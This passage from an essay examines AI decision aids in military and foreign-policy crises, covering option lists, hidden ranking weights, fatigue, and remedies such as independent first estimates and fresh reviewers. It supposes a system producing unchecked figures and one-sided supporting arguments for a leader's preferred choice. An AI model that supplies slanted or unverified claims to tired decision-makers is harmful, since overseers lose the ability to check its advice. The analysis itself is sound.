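Colonel John Ohlund, who led the Air Force programme, argued that machines keep options open because they explore many courses of action, though commanders carry out only a few of them. This helps a battle manager because, if storms close one airfield, a plan that uses another is already on the screen.

But a long list of options can have little variety. In DASH-2, as Breaking Defense describes it, the targets, aircraft and weapons were fixed in advance, so every answer was a plan for a strike. If the committee in the port case asks for ways to retake the port by force, the system may return forty plans, none of which will be talks. The committee has narrowed its choice by the way it worded the request, and this can be harder to notice in a list of forty than in a list of three, because the longer list looks complete.

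A long list can also reduce how many options the group compares. In a two-hour discussion, a committee can spend 20 minutes on each of six options, but only three minutes on each of forty. It will probably read only the top few, in which case the machine's ranking determines what it discusses.

The ranking in turn depends on weights that the committee may never see. In the committee's own comparison of four options, the blockade came first. If a system gave a weight of 13 instead of 3 to getting the troops out soon, the same scores would put the air strike first, and nothing on the list would look wrong to the committee.

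Finally, a long list of options could strengthen leaders' belief that they have no choice. If a system rates 299 of 300 options as unacceptable, a minister may conclude that the government has considered every option, even though all 300 were answers to the same narrow question.

A machine-made list is therefore most likely to widen the range of options a group considers if someone asks for different kinds of options, including diplomacy and doing nothing, and if the group first sees them unranked. This is a reasonable inference from how lists work, but the Air Force trials did not compare ways of requesting or presenting options.

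### A remedy for narrowing, or the last voice in the room

People proposed AI as a remedy for poor crisis decisions long before it could do much. In *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Russ Berkoff (1997), a US Army major, asked how an AI adviser might have changed American decisions in the Cuban missile crisis, including the neglect of contingency plans, and in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. He concluded that it would have helped. He expected it to suggest alternatives and consequences, and to give each new administration a perfect memory of what earlier ones had learned.

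The thesis is a useful statement of the hope but not evidence that it is justified, because Berkoff imagined a machine whose abilities he could choose, and he knew how both crises had ended.

The case is stronger today because existing systems can do much of what he imagined, and because they can supply what tired people tend to lose. According to George, people under acute stress pay less attention to the side effects of options and are less able to improvise. In the sleep experiments, tired people kept to a plan after circumstances had changed. On the eighth day, a system could remind the committee that it dropped sanctions as an option on the second day, explain why, and point out that the reason no longer holds. Going back over all the known options is the sixth of Janis and Mann's criteria, and it is tedious work that exhausted people are likely to skip.

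The same stamina does harm once the humans have stopped checking the system's claims. Suppose that at three in the morning the foreign minister doubts that neutral states will tolerate the blockade. Within seconds the system produces four reasons why they will, with figures. Nobody has the energy to check them, so the minister lets the matter drop. When two human advisers argue all night, both get tired, so a weak case may lose its defender as well as its critics. The system can keep defending a weak case after its critics are too tired to object.

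The leader's own wishes can make this worse. A prime minister who already prefers the blockade can ask for arguments in its favour as often as he likes, and even a system that is neither faulty nor misaligned can provide them. Flattering subordinates do the same for a leader who is bolstering a choice, though unlike the system they have to rest. He could also ask for the arguments against, and a good system would provide them, but his tired committee would then have to judge between two fluent cases.

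Berkoff saw part of the danger, warning that engineers build their own biases into software and that officials would use AI for political ends. He proposed spreading AI through the whole decision system so that no side gained an advantage. That would help if different departments' systems made different mistakes, but Kelly and colleagues found shared failures, which is a reason to doubt that they would.

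The machine is probably more useful for suggesting options than for evaluating them. A bad suggestion takes up a few minutes of the committee's time, provided that somebody rejects it. A slanted evaluation can change the decision, and a tired group will have trouble noticing the slant. Either way, the benefit depends on somebody being alert enough to reject bad advice.

### Remedies and how far anyone has tested them

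The easiest safeguard is for members to write down their own options and estimates before they consult the machine. This keeps their errors more independent of the machine's and leaves a record of what the machine added. It also has the most direct experimental support. In Swaroop's experiment, hurried people accepted fewer of the AI's bad answers if they had answered first. But they were solving puzzles alone and were not sleep-deprived, and the experiment didn't test whether a tired committee considers more kinds of option after writing its own list.

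Rest rotas reduce the fatigue itself. Under the formula, if rest brings a committee's typical error back from 15 hours to 10, the committee should reduce the machine's weight from 0.69 to 0.50, and so it takes on less of any hidden bias in the machine's estimates. The evidence for rotas comes mainly from laboratory studies of recovery sleep, not from trials with crisis staffs.

A fresh reviewer is someone who has slept, has not sat through the meetings, and reads the main recommendation before the group acts on it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the members of a tired committee share the same blind spots and together have a 50 per cent chance of catching a false report. Adding a rested outsider who judges independently and has a 70 per cent chance of catching it would raise the chance that someone does to 85 per cent. Another tired member with the same blind spots would add nothing.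 The outsider may, however, know too little of the background to see what is wrong. The reviewer also has to read the original reports, because someone who reads only the machine's summary will repeat its mistakes.

George suggests that groups adopt norms for each part of their work, so that someone is responsible for searching for options and someone for testing them. He also recommends rehearsals for new leaders before their first crisis. He reports no trial of these measures, though Schafer and Crichlow's finding that groups with methodical procedures made fewer mistakes gives the norms some indirect support. A rehearsal could include a wrong recommendation from the AI system, so that people learn to recognize one when they are busy.

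He is less hopeful about two popular ideas. Recent experience in Washington had made him doubt that a devil's advocate, a member assigned to argue against the majority, does much good in foreign policy. Repeated reorganisations of the foreign policy machinery had brought only small and uneven improvements. An AI devil's advocate might fail for the same reasons as a human one, since the group would know that its objections are part of a routine.

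Designers could also build systems that flag problems instead of recommending actions. Such a system might flag a report that contradicts an earlier one, or a plan that relies on a port that has closed. The group then has to work out what to do, so it keeps practising its own judgment. In the Berlin experiment, tired students coped better without the aid if it had earlier left the repairs to them, which gives this approach some indirect support.

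Flags also have weaknesses. People may stop looking for problems that the system has not flagged, and they may miss the flags, as Clegg's early-morning participants missed the red light. Testing flags and recommendations with the same tired group and the same errors would show which does less harm.

No set of rules will suit every leader. George contrasts Franklin Roosevelt, who was freewheeling and often seemed impulsive, with the orderly and introverted Richard Nixon. He warns that a leader who fears depending on advisers may overcompensate and lose the benefit of good advice. A leader could make the same mistake with a machine. If the system in the port case has no bias, a tired committee that refuses to use it will have a typical error of 15 hours, instead of the 8.3 hours it could have had with the system.
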